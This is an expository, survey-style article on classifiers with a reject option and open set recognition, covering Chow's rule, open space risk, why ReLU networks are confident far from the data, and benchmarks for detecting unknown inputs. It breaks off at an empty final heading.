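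A dependent rejector can sometimes detect novelty too. Hendrickx and colleagues mention a support vector machine that rejects inputs unusually far from the border between the classes. In the two-class example, rejecting inputs when |x| is below 0.69 or above 3.33 would reproduce the two tests exactly. With a second measurement this no longer works, because an input can move any distance parallel to the border without changing its score.

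The kinds of rejection a classifier can support also depend on what its model has learned. A model of the joint distribution of inputs and classes yields both p(x) and the posteriors, so it supports both kinds. But the joint distribution is hard to estimate when each input has many measurements, and much of the estimation effort goes into regions of the input space that matter for neither test. A model of p(x) alone supports only novelty rejection. Logistic regression, support vector machines and standard neural networks model only how the class depends on the input, and Hendrickx and colleagues list them as suitable only for ambiguity rejection.

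## The argument that the region of acceptance has no bound

In the two-class example, Chow's rule labels an unknown input at x = 20 as a B with near certainty. Boult and colleagues argue that thresholds on the posterior fail in this way for common classifiers generally. They build on Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, who gave the first formal definition of open set recognition, the task of labelling inputs from known classes while rejecting unknown ones. The argument has four steps:

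1. A posterior compares the known classes only with one another, so the input density cancels out of it.
2. In common models, confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the classes.
3. The region of acceptance is therefore infinite at any reject threshold t above zero.
4. Nothing in the training data supports the labels in the distant parts of that region.

The cancellation is simple algebra. The claim about confidence holds for many common models but not all. Whether the region counts as infinite depends on how one measures the inputs.

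### Why rarity has no effect

Chow's rule does not depend on how rare an input is, because the input density cancels when the classes are compared, as it did in the 1957 machine, leaving only the priors and the ratio of the class densities. At x = 20 the density of class B is about 10⁻⁷⁹, and only about one B in 10⁸⁰ would lie at 20 or beyond. But the density of class A is even smaller, about 10⁻⁹⁶. The odds are e⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of B, and the posterior of B is below 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so standard double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1.

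This posterior is correct for someone who already knows that the input is an A or a B. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) explains that a neural network's softmax output indicates which known class fits the input best, but a class can fit much better than the others and still fit very badly.

### Certainty along almost every ray

Many classifiers give each class k a linear score, wₖ · x + bₖ, where wₖ holds one weight per measurement and bₖ is a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into posteriors. Logistic regression works this way, and so does the last layer of a typical deep network, with the network's internal features in place of x. The true posteriors also have this form when the classes are normally distributed with the same spread. In the two-class example, B's score minus A's is 2x.

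To see what happens far away, start at the origin and travel in a fixed direction u, so that x = αu and α grows. Let k be the class with the largest value of wₖ · u, and suppose for now that no other class ties with it. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of k's score gives

P(k | αu) = 1 / (1 + sum over all other classes j of exp(bⱼ − bₖ − αgⱼ))

where gⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ) · u. Every gⱼ is positive, because k has the largest value of wₖ · u. As α grows, each exponential shrinks to zero and the posterior of k approaches 1.

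A tie between classes j and k requires (wₖ − wⱼ) · u = 0. If no two classes have identical weights, the directions that satisfy this equation for each pair form a hyperplane through the origin. A direction chosen at random lies outside all of these hyperplanes with probability 1, so the result holds along almost every ray. The exceptions run parallel to a boundary between two classes. Starting the ray from another point changes only the constants in the exponentials, so the limit is the same.

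Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, extended this result to a widely used family of deep networks. They also pointed out that temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant to make a network less confident, cannot remove the problem. In the linear case, dividing the scores by 10 divides every gⱼ by 10, so the posterior still approaches 1, but over a distance ten times as long.

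The formula also shows how little a stricter reject threshold achieves. Suppose there are K classes with equal constants, and let g be the smallest of the gⱼ. Chow's rule then accepts every point on the ray beyond

α = ln((K − 1)(1 − t) / t) / g

With ten classes and g = 1, this distance is 6.8 at t = 0.01 and 16.0 at t = 0.000001. Making the threshold 10,000 times smaller multiplies the distance by only about 2.4.

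Lowering the threshold t makes Chow's rule reject more known inputs. In the two-class example, the rule at t = 0.000001 rejects everything between −6.9 and 6.9, so it accepts only about two known inputs in a billion. It still accepts x = 20 and everything beyond.

With more than one measurement, the rejected region can also be infinite, but its share of the space shrinks as the area considered grows. If we add to the example a second measurement that has the same distribution in both classes, the rule at t = 0.1 rejects a strip 2.2 units wide along the boundary between the classes. The strip covers 1.4% of a disc of radius 100 around the origin and 0.14% of a disc of radius 1,000.

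Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, make the same argument about support vector machines, where distance from the boundary is the measure of confidence. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate it with a flat boundary that separates dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon, which was not among the training classes, falls on the dogs' side, and the classifier labels it a dog because nothing limits how far the dog region extends.

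### When the tails have a different shape

Linear scores are only one possibility. Suppose that class B in the example has variance 4 instead of 1, while everything else stays the same. The logarithm of the odds of B to A is then

(x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/8 − ln 2

At x = −20 this is about 125, so the classifier labels the input B with near certainty, although it lies on A's side. Far enough out in any direction, a wide distribution has a higher density than a narrow one. Without a reject option, the classifier labels x as A only between −3.57 and 0.24. At t = 0.2 it never labels an input A, because A's posterior peaks at 79.6%, below the required 80%. It accepts every input below −4.37 or above 1.04 and labels it B.

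The region of acceptance is still unbounded in this case, but confidence no longer grows steadily with distance. A's posterior peaks at x = −1.67. As x decreases from there, the classification first becomes less certain and then changes to B with high confidence.

With other tails, the region can be finite. The Cauchy distribution has a peak like the normal distribution's but much heavier tails, which fall off only as 1/x². If both classes follow Cauchy distributions with scale 1, centred on −1 and +1, the posterior of B is

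P(B | x) = ½ + x / (x² + 2)

The posterior probability of the more likely class peaks at 85% at x = 1.41, then falls back toward 50%. At a rejection threshold of t = 0.2, Chow's rule accepts only inputs between 0.78 and 2.55 from zero. If t is below 0.146, the rule rejects every input.

The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, lies between these cases. With scale 1 and the same centres, the density of B is e² times that of A at every x above 1, so the posterior probability of B stays at 88% however far away the input is. At t = 0.2 the rule accepts all distant inputs, and at t = 0.1 it rejects every input.

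| Class densities | Label and posterior at x = −20 | Label and posterior at x = 20 | Region of acceptance at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in both classes | A, almost 100% | B, almost 100% | everything more than 0.69 from zero |
| Normal, variance 4 in class B | B, almost 100% | B, almost 100% | below −4.37 and above 1.04 |
| Laplace, scale 1 in both classes | A, 88% | B, 88% | everything more than 0.69 from zero |
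| Cauchy, scale 1 in both classes | A, 55% | B, 55% | between 0.78 and 2.55 from zero |

The missing bound therefore comes from the combination of Chow's rule and the modelled tails. If the ratio between the class densities grows without limit far from the data, as it does for normal distributions and linear softmax scores, the rule accepts distant inputs at any positive threshold t. If the ratio levels off, acceptance depends on t and the priors.

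But heavy tails are not a reliable safeguard. The Cauchy classifier rejects x = 20 as ambiguous because A and B fit it about equally badly. If B were nine times as common as A, the posterior of B would approach 90% as x moved away from zero in either direction, and at t = 0.2 the rule would again accept every sufficiently distant input. Heavy tails also make distant known inputs common. In the Cauchy example with equal priors, 27% of known inputs lie more than 2.55 from zero, and the rule rejects them all.

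### What the data can support

Training data provide very little evidence about which model of the tails is correct. Among a million Bs drawn from the normal distribution in the example, the largest would typically be near 6. A label at x = 20 therefore depends on extending a formula well beyond the largest observation, and small errors in the formula can reverse the label. If a designer estimates the variance of A as 1 and that of B as 1.01, the fitted model labels everything below −402 as B. With 1,000 examples per class, the sampling error in a variance is typically about 4.5%, so chance can decide which class the model assigns to both ends of the line.

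Flat boundaries are also unstable far from the data. Scheirer and colleagues show how one more training example can tilt the boundary of a support vector machine. A tilt of one degree barely matters near the data, but 1,000 units away it moves the boundary by about 17 units.

To justify rejecting such inputs, they appeal to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to prefer one. Far from the data, every label, known or unknown, would then be equally likely. If the labels were A, B and a single "unknown", B would have a probability of one third at x = 20, and Chow's rule would reject the input at any t below two thirds. If each of many unknown classes had its own label, B's probability would be even lower.

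Indifference is too strong a position when a designer knows something the training examples do not show. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier could label a catalytic converter as worse than any in their training data because they knew which way the measurements move as a converter ages. Without such knowledge, the only basis for labelling an input far from the training data is the mathematical form of the model.

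This is consistent with the proof that Chow's rule is optimal, because the proof concerns an average over known inputs. In the example with two normal distributions, suppose the rule at t = 0.1 is changed to also reject everything more than 10 units from zero. This removes an infinite part of the region of acceptance but raises the average loss, which was 0.0701, by only about 10⁻²⁰. Two rules can therefore be practically equal by Chow's measure even though one accepts unknown inputs that the other rejects.

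### Two definitions of open space risk

If the average over known inputs cannot separate these rules, some other quantity has to. Scheirer and colleagues proposed open space risk. For one known class, take a large ball that contains all of its training examples and all the open space that the classifier assigns to it. Their 2013 definition is

open space risk = (volume of open space given the label) / (volume of all space given the label)

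Both volumes are inside the ball, and the denominator includes the labelled space near the training examples as well as the labelled open space, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. A classifier should minimize a weighted sum of this risk and its error on the training data.

Boult and colleagues' 2019 version has the same numerator but divides only by the labelled volume near the training examples. This ratio has no upper limit.

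In the example, suppose that open space begins 5 units from zero. At t = 0.1, the rule labels every x above 1.10 as B. The part of this region near the data, from 1.10 to 5, is 3.9 units long. The length of the part in open space depends on the largest value that x can take.

| Largest possible x | Labelled open space | 2013 ratio | 2019 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.79 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.96 | 24 |
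| 1,000 | 995 | 0.996 | 255 |
| no limit | infinite | approaches 1 | infinite |

If r is the 2019 ratio, the 2013 ratio is r / (1 + r), so both definitions rank classifiers in the same order when they use the same regions. But under the 2013 definition every classifier has "bounded" open space risk, because the ratio cannot exceed 1. The formal objection to Chow's rule, that its open space risk is infinite, therefore requires the 2019 definition.

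Later papers do not always distinguish the two. Mahdavi and Carvalho conclude that classifiers of Chow's type have infinite open space risk, but the denominator they describe includes the labelled open space, which would limit the risk to 1. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) and *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) both use the fraction. The 2024 paper also extends it to several classes by adding up the open space that is given any known label.

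Scheirer and colleagues also apply the measure inconsistently. They consider a classifier that labels only a slab, the space between two parallel planes, and assign it zero risk because the slab's share of a ball's volume approaches zero as the ball grows. That calculation divides by the volume of the whole ball, but their definition divides by the labelled volume. With two or more measurements, almost all of an endless slab is far from the training data, so by their definition its risk approaches 1, as it does for the half of the space on one side of a single plane.

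They presented the formula as only one possibility. A more precise definition might include losses, class densities and priors, but these are not known for unknown classes, so it would need further assumptions. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call the formula a qualitative description. Bendale and Boult note that the formula doesn't specify how or in which space to measure distance, and they recommend using a network's internal features rather than the input pixels.

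### Real inputs have limits

An image cannot lie infinitely far from the training data, because each pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their theorem does not directly apply to images. Boult has since accepted the point as well. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija, Boult and colleagues prove in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) that a network's features are bounded if its inputs are.

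Their proof puts a box around all the features the network can produce. They then modify the classifier to reject any feature vector outside the box and leave every other decision unchanged. The modified classifier has finite open space risk. The proof assumes activation functions with bounded outputs, which excludes some popular ones, but any continuous network has bounded outputs when its inputs come from a closed and bounded range. Almost any algorithm can therefore meet the requirement of bounded open space risk, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues dropped it from their definitions.

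The modified classifier is no safer than the original, since it rejects only inputs that cannot occur. Similarly, limiting x to 1,000 in the example makes the 2019 ratio finite, at 255, but the classifier still labels x = 20 as B. A finite bound protects against unknown inputs only if it is close to the known data.

Limits on each measurement also leave a great deal of open space when there are many measurements. Scheirer and colleagues approximate the 2013 risk of a linear classifier by placing the training data in a small ball inside a larger one, which gives

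1 − (small radius / large radius)ᵈ

where d is the number of measurements. If the larger radius is only twice the smaller, the risk is 0.75 with two measurements and 0.999 with ten. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, and the corresponding 2019 ratio is about 10²³⁶. That is finite, but it offers no more reassurance than infinity would.

In reply to the objection, Bendale and Boult granted that a network's activations are bounded in theory, but pointed to evidence from "fooling" images, which networks label with near certainty even though people cannot recognise anything in them. These images stay within the normal range of pixel values.

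### Volume is not probability

A classifier makes no mistakes in a region where no inputs occur, even if the region is infinite. The share of unknown inputs that the classifier accepts depends on where those inputs fall. Suppose they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and compare Chow's rule at t = 0.1 with a version that also applies the earlier density test and so rejects every input more than 3.33 from zero.

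| Standard deviation of the unknown inputs | Accepted by Chow's rule | Accepted with the density test added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 91% | 17% |

Bounding the region of acceptance removes most of the errors when the unknown inputs are widely scattered, but almost none when they lie among the known ones, even though the labelled volume goes from infinite to finite.

Volume also depends on the choice of scale. Replacing x with y = x / (1 + |x|) squeezes the whole line into the interval from −1 to 1. At each point, this multiplies both class densities by the same factor, which cancels in the posteriors, so Chow's decisions stay the same. The label B now covers the values of y from 0.52 to 1, open space begins at 0.83, and the 2019 ratio drops from infinity to 0.54. Whether the region of acceptance is infinite therefore depends on the scale as well as the classifier.

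Scheirer and colleagues use volume because they have no distribution for the unknown inputs, and with no reason to favor any region, it is natural to spread them evenly. But an even distribution over an infinite space is impossible, since its total probability could not be 1. They therefore consider only a large ball, and the result depends on the size of the ball and on the scale of measurement. The measure is useful as a warning that a classifier gives labels without evidence, but it cannot predict an error rate.

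Such a prediction needs an assumption about the unknown inputs. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) makes one for a type of network that assigns each class a fixed point in feature space. It separates the question of whether the region of acceptance is bounded from that of how many unknown inputs fall inside it. If the feature vectors of unknown inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, an upper limit on the share the network accepts falls exponentially with the number of features, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is very unlikely to pass close to any particular class.

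Real unknown inputs may be less evenly spread. Jafarzadeh and colleagues consider overlap between the features of known and unknown inputs at least as serious a problem as distant features. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, a classifier tested on bird photographs accepted 16% of all unknown inputs, but 44% of those to which it gave a posterior of at least 90%. Better features improved its accuracy on known classes but did not eliminate these confident errors on similar unknown inputs. If most unknown inputs resemble known classes, a bound on distance addresses the smaller part of the problem.

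### What Chow's rule was for

Another objection is that it is unfair to criticise Chow's rule for failing at a task it was never meant to perform. Chow presented the 1970 paper as a study of the trade-off between errors and rejections, and the 1957 model assumed that every character belonged to one of the machine's known classes. Geng and colleagues likewise describe classification with a reject option as a closed-set task, in which rejection prevents confusion between known classes. They warn against mistaking it for open set recognition.

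This defends the theorem, but not the common practice of using a posterior threshold to screen out unknown inputs. Mahdavi and Carvalho say that Chow's rule prevents misclassification among known classes but is insufficient for unknown ones. They also argue that Bayes' theorem cannot be applied properly when some classes are missing, which is a separate and more doubtful claim. The narrower criticism does not depend on that claim. For any model whose class densities diverge in the tails, no positive t makes Chow's rule reject inputs merely because they are far from everything the classifier has seen.

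## How trained models respond to unknown inputs

Hein and colleagues extended the proof for linear models to deep networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which sums its weighted inputs to a number z and outputs max(0, z). Their theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but real unknown inputs are usually much closer. Networks tend to be less confident on these than on known inputs, so a confidence threshold rejects some of them.

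### Near certainty far from the data

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take a small network with one measurement and two classes, in which

(score of B) − (score of A) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 3)

The difference is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 3, and equals 6 − x above 3. The posterior of B peaks at 95% at x = 3 and falls back to 50% at x = 6. At x = 20 the difference is −14, and the network assigns the input to A with a posterior of 99.9999%.

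The proof follows a ray outward from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From there, the scores are linear, and the posterior of one class approaches 1 as it does in a linear model.

This happens in almost every direction if inputs can be arbitrarily large, every layer is piecewise linear, and no two classes have identical weights within a region. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs all qualify, as do the usual pooling steps. The small network breaks the condition on weights when x is negative, because both scores have the same slope there, and the posterior stays at 50% however negative x becomes. Hein and colleagues find such a coincidence hard to imagine in a normally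 trained network, but they have no proof that training rules it out.

An unknown input need not be scaled far before a network becomes highly confident about it. Hein and colleagues trained networks on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then multiplied all the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence (its largest softmax output) reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

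Most of these scaled images have values above the maximum brightness, so Hein and colleagues also clipped the values to the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the clipped images on every network. The theorem doesn't cover clipped images, but the method behind it still finds confident errors among them. At a factor of 8.1, though, about 88% of the values are at the maximum, which would be true of few photographs.

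In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce "fooling" images. The algorithm changes images at random, keeps those that raise the network's confidence in some class, and repeats. They tested a classifier that misread only 0.94% of real digits. For each of the ten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

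A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was harder to fool with noise. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 22%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. An algorithm that evolved regular patterns instead of separate pixels reached a median of 88% in 5,000 generations. Some of the patterns contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit classifier with the fooling images as an extra class, but evolution found new images that fooled each retrained network. Bendale and Boult reported that a threshold on the softmax output improved the rejection of unknown inputs somewhat but did not solve the problem.

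These images came from a deliberate search for high confidence, so they show that confident errors exist but not how often they occur by chance. Hein and colleagues tested each of four networks on smoothed noise images and found average confidences from 46% to 83%. When they searched slightly altered versions of the same images for high confidence, the average rose to 100% for all four.

They also tried to fix the problem through training. Their method adds noise images to the training data, searches near each one for the image that gives the network's highest confidence, and penalizes that confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and a new search for high-confidence noise raised it only to 11%. Accuracy on known images did not fall. But confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds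 of objects, stayed at 76%. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced near certainty, as the theorem implies, although the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

### Lower confidence on ordinary unknown inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested inputs that were not designed to fool a network. Their detector uses only the largest softmax output as its confidence score. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

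| Known inputs | Unknown inputs | Mean confidence on unknown inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Characters in various typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| News stories on 40 subjects | Stories on 12 other subjects | 47% | 95% |
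| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |

The digit classifier is 91% confident on average that random noise is a digit. Its confidence on real digits is usually higher still, so ranking inputs by confidence puts a digit above a noise image nine times out of ten. The posterior is therefore useful for ordering inputs, even though it is badly wrong as a probability. Chow's rule sets its threshold from costs and assumes the posterior is correct. At t = 0.5 it rejects inputs with confidence below 50%, which can be at most 18% of the noise images, because a larger share would pull the average under 91%. A designer who instead sets the threshold just below the typical confidence on real digits can reject many more.

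A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly. Hein and colleagues set each threshold so that the network accepted 95% of known images, then counted how many unknown images it also accepted.

| Network trained on | Test images | Mean confidence | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Known digits | 99% | 95% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82% | 37% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 65% | 12% |
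| MNIST | Noise | 46% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Known photographs | 95% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 83% | 82% |

The CIFAR-10 network separates house numbers from known photographs with an AUROC of 85%, but it accepts 78% of the house numbers when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of the known photographs. That threshold has to be low because the network gives many known photographs low confidence, and most house numbers score above the threshold.

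Classifiers that are more accurate on known classes are usually better at detecting unknown ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and tested them on the rest. Across several standard data sets and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Part of that correlation comes from differences between data sets, since handwritten digits, for example, are easy both to classify and to tell from other digits. But the relation also held when the data set stayed the same. Among ImageNet networks of different designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

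Vaze and colleagues used this relation to improve the simple softmax detector. They trained the classifier for longer, with more varied versions of each image and other standard refinements. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, AUROC rose from the previously published 57.7% to 82.7%. They also replaced the softmax output with the maximum logit, which is the largest class score before the softmax. Suppose a two-class network produces scores of 10 and 5 for one image and 5 and 0 for another. The largest softmax output is 99.3% for both images, but the maximum logit is 10 for the first and 5 for the second. Across six tests, better training raised AUROC by about 14 points on average, and using the maximum logit added about 2 more. The result matched the best specialised methods of the time, so much of those methods' apparent progress may have come from better classifiers.

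The kind of unknown class affected AUROC more than the number of unknown classes did. Vaze and colleagues ranked candidate unknown classes from ImageNet by their distance from the known classes in a tree of concepts. With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC was 78.7% for the 1,000 most distant classes and 72.8% for the 1,000 nearest. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

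### Why unfamiliar images get lower scores

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for these results. A network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called features. Training produces features that respond to patterns, such as a wing or a wheel, that are useful for identifying the known classes. An unknown object activates fewer of these features, so every class score tends to be low. On this account, the network detects the absence of familiar features but cannot detect new ones.

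In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class activated about ten features above a level of 1, compared with about six for an image from one of the other four classes. To check that the missing features belonged to the object and not the background, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes and dogs, and blurred the objects in the photographs. Features that weakened must have depended on the object. Across 857 images of unknown objects such as bottles and cats, low activity in these features explained nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. The lowest maximum logit was 7.5 points below the average for known images, and these features accounted for 6.2 of those points.

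The hypothesis implies that hiding a known object makes it look unknown. Blurring the known objects did have this effect, reducing the AUROC from 67% to 54%, barely better than guessing. The hypothesis also implies that training on additional classes helps, because it produces more specific features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 others to the training data raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%, even though the detector did not use the scores of the added classes.

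Dietterich and Guyer also expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for their spread. In their tests it did, by 88% to 60% on CIFAR-10. But in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared 21 detectors on eight more recent networks, and versions of the Mahalanobis distance did best on six of them. The winning versions first rescale every feature vector to the same length. The distance's poor result in 2022 may therefore have had more to do with the networks and the version of the method tested than with the familiarity hypothesis.

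If the hypothesis is right, an unknown object with many familiar features should pass as known. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". A photograph showing a known and an unknown object together causes the same problem, since the known object activates all its usual features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) adds that a detector relying on familiar features consistently misses anomalies whose new features the network doesn't represent well. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that small weights in the last layer suppress features that could help separate known from unknown classes. Their detector uses the features both before and after this weighting.

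In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's predictions drift toward a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, it is each class's share of the training data, so with ten equally common classes, the predicted probability of each class drifts toward 10%.

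The experiments used eight data sets of images and text. Strangeness was measured by how easily a small model could be trained to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. In general, the stranger the inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant, except when the inputs had been altered to cause wrong predictions.

The mechanism resembles Dietterich and Guyer's. The weights in later layers respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, and the features of unfamiliar inputs lie only partly along those directions. These features therefore shrink from layer to layer, until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining constants gave almost exactly the best constant prediction.

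Most of their strange inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects, still belonged to known classes, so the result does not directly concern unknown classes. Confidence also does not always fall as inputs become stranger. Hein and colleagues found that the digit network's confidence drops steadily from letters to clothing to noise, as expected from the drift, but the CIFAR-10 network is more confident about noise than about photographs of other objects.

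Kang and colleagues also tested whether the drift could produce abstention. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under these rewards, a label is worth more than abstaining only if its probability of being correct exceeds 80%, so choosing the action with the highest predicted reward is Chow's rule at t = 0.2. With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts toward it should abstain. The network did abstain more often as the images became less like the training data, and its advantage in reward over a standard classifier grew. But the standard classifier always had to give a label, so the comparison mostly measures the value of a reject option. Letting the standard classifier abstain when its highest softmax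 output fell below 80% might have achieved much the same.

### How both findings can be true

The drift and the theorem of Hein and colleagues are compatible, although they seem to predict opposite behaviour for strange inputs, because an input can be strange in its direction or in its length. A photograph of an unknown animal is strange in direction, since its pixel values are ordinary but their arrangement is unfamiliar. The theorem is about length, and applies when the arrangement stays the same and the values are multiplied without limit.

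Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the highest class score exceeds every other score by g times the distance from the origin. Let g be 1 in a familiar direction and 0.1 in an unfamiliar one, where the features respond weakly.

| Distance from the origin | Confidence, familiar direction | Confidence, unfamiliar direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 23% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.96% |

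At a distance of 10 from the origin, where the known inputs might lie, a threshold on confidence easily rejects the unfamiliar input. At a distance of 100, it accepts both the familiar and the unfamiliar input. The theory of Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length 1 or less and mainly considers networks without added constants (bias terms). Multiplying the input of such a network by 1,000 multiplies its scores by 1,000, so scaling an input up far enough turns even a tiny lead for one class into near certainty.

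The theorem is therefore a poor guide to average behaviour on images, whose pixel values have limits. It matters more for measurements without natural limits, where a faulty sensor or an amount of money entered in the wrong unit can produce a very large input.

### Mistakes and unknown inputs on one scale

Tests of unknown-input detectors usually count accepting a known input as correct, even if the classifier then mislabels it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues objected in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that users want to avoid wrong labels, whatever the cause.

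Suppose a classifier receives 100 known images, of which it would mislabel 10, and 20 unknown ones. One detector rejects exactly the 20 unknown images. Another rejects 12 unknown images and 8 of the 10 known images that the classifier would mislabel. Both detectors accept 100 images, 10 of them with wrong labels, so they are equally useful. But on the usual test, the first gets a perfect score, while the second loses points for accepting 8 unknown images and rejecting 8 known ones.

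Jaeger and colleagues scored every method by the area under the risk-coverage curve and counted any wrong label as an error. They compared methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and networks trained to predict their own errors, from fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. The test data included tissue images, wildlife photographs, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and classes missing from training. The plain softmax response performed best overall.

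That ranking depends on the mixture of inputs. Most of the changes in the test data kept the same classes, which suits a score that reflects doubt between known classes. For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out known images that the classifier had mislabelled, so that they would not obscure the result. Their single measure therefore allowed methods to be compared across different causes of error, but it did not show how well one score works when unknown inputs and mistakes on known classes occur together in realistic proportions.

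### Near and far unknowns

Recent benchmarks group unknown inputs by how closely they resemble the known classes. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) defines near unknowns as classes absent from training but similar in meaning to the known ones, and far unknowns as inputs with substantially different content or from a different domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 photographs are near and handwritten digits are far.

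In the widely used OpenOOD benchmark for ImageNet, SSB-hard and NINCO are the near out-of-distribution datasets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are the far ones, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). SSB-hard consists of the unknown classes that Vaze and colleagues chose as most similar to the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, which labels 91.5% of known images correctly, on all five datasets and on a harder one of their own. The threshold again accepts 95% of known images.

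| Unknown images | Kind | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% |
| Textures | far | 21.2% |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | near | 65.0% |

Each figure comes from the best of 21 detectors on that set, so a designer who must choose a detector before seeing the unknown inputs should expect worse results. However, some of the older sets contain objects that belong to ImageNet classes, and accepting those is not an error. When Rozumnyi and colleagues combined cleaned samples from 11 such sets, the best detector accepted 12.2% of them.

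Their own set comes from mistakes in ImageNet, whose validation images include some with a wrong label and a true class outside the 1,000. One image labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a different kind of fish. Trained annotators reviewed 2,597 images that an earlier project had left without a class and identified 655 that clearly show an object from outside the list. People had already mistakenly given these images a known label, so they are harder than a typical unknown image, and the 65% does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

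Classifiers that are more accurate on known images again tend to be better at detecting unknown ones, but the improvement is limited. ResNet50, an older network, labels 84.9% of known images correctly and accepts 80% of the new set. The best conventional classifier, DINOv3, has 6.7 billion parameters and accepts 64% of the new set.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with class names written as text. Given only the names of the known classes, the best model accepted 72% of the unknown images. They then had a language model list about 20 close relatives of each known class, which gave roughly 19,600 extra names. Rejecting images that matched these names better than the known ones reduced the share of unknown images accepted to 51%. When they supplied the true names of the 522 unknown classes, the share fell to 6%.

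The image features of the best models therefore contain enough information to tell most of these objects apart. Knowledge of which other classes to expect is missing, and this also limits a garbage class.

### Questions without an answer

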